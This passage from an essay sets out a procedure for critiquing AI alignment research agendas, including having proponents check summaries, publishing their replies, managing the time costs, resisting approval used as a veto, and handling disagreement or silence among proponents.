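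6. Publish with the reply. The proponents see the finished critique a week or two before it appears and can write a response of a fixed length, which the critic prints unedited.

When no one has written down the group's agenda, the second step becomes the kind of reconstruction that Jenner, Matolcsi and others attempted, and takes far longer.

The procedure also protects critics. If a member of the group confirms the claim about superhuman agents in June and says in September that forecasts only ever helped to find bugs, readers can compare the two statements. They can also see if a critic presents one version of the claim in the summary and attacks another in the conclusion.

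### What it costs

Asking proponents to check a summary takes time. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project each spent at least 25 hours on it. The procedure for critics takes much less work, but even two rounds of letters could take a month, and a company may release a new plan in the meantime. A proponent of a popular agenda could also receive a dozen summaries a year. The group behind the agenda can reduce this work by keeping one approved statement on its website, so that critics need to ask only about what it leaves out.

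The procedure is worth the effort only for a large critique. Davis is right that nobody should have to pass a test before pointing out a mistake, so a critic with one objection to one published claim only needs to quote the claim and make the objection.

Proponents may also try to use approval as a veto, either by asking for small changes until the critic gives up or by answering only, "You have misunderstood us." The critic should ask for approval of the summary alone, set a deadline and publish whatever the answer is. A proponent who rejects the summary should have to say which sentence is wrong and what should replace it. If the replacement contradicts something the group published earlier, the critic can print both and ask when the view changed.

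Critics may soften their judgement of someone who has just helped them. Jenner, Lang and Chan consulted Wentworth about natural abstractions, and one of them later wished they had criticised his optimism more sharply. Critics can guard against this by writing down their main objection before the first conversation and changing it only if they can name the fact that changed their mind.

Proponents often disagree with each other. If one auditor confirms that the method should work on superhuman agents and another denies it, the critic should report both views, not just the one that is easier to refute. An objection to the first auditor's claim then applies to that auditor, and to the group only if something the group does depends on the claim. Researchers at Russell's centre disagreed in this way about assistance games, so a critic who had asked only Russell or only Chan would have misrepresented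 the centre.

Proponents sometimes don't answer when a critic asks them to check a summary, because they are busy or because their company may forbid them to comment. The critic can then publish using the dated quotations, say whom they asked and when, and promise to add any later correction at the top of the text. Silence doesn't show that the proponents approve of the summary or that they have something to hide. A critic who could find only an old statement should say how old it is, because the group may have changed its views.
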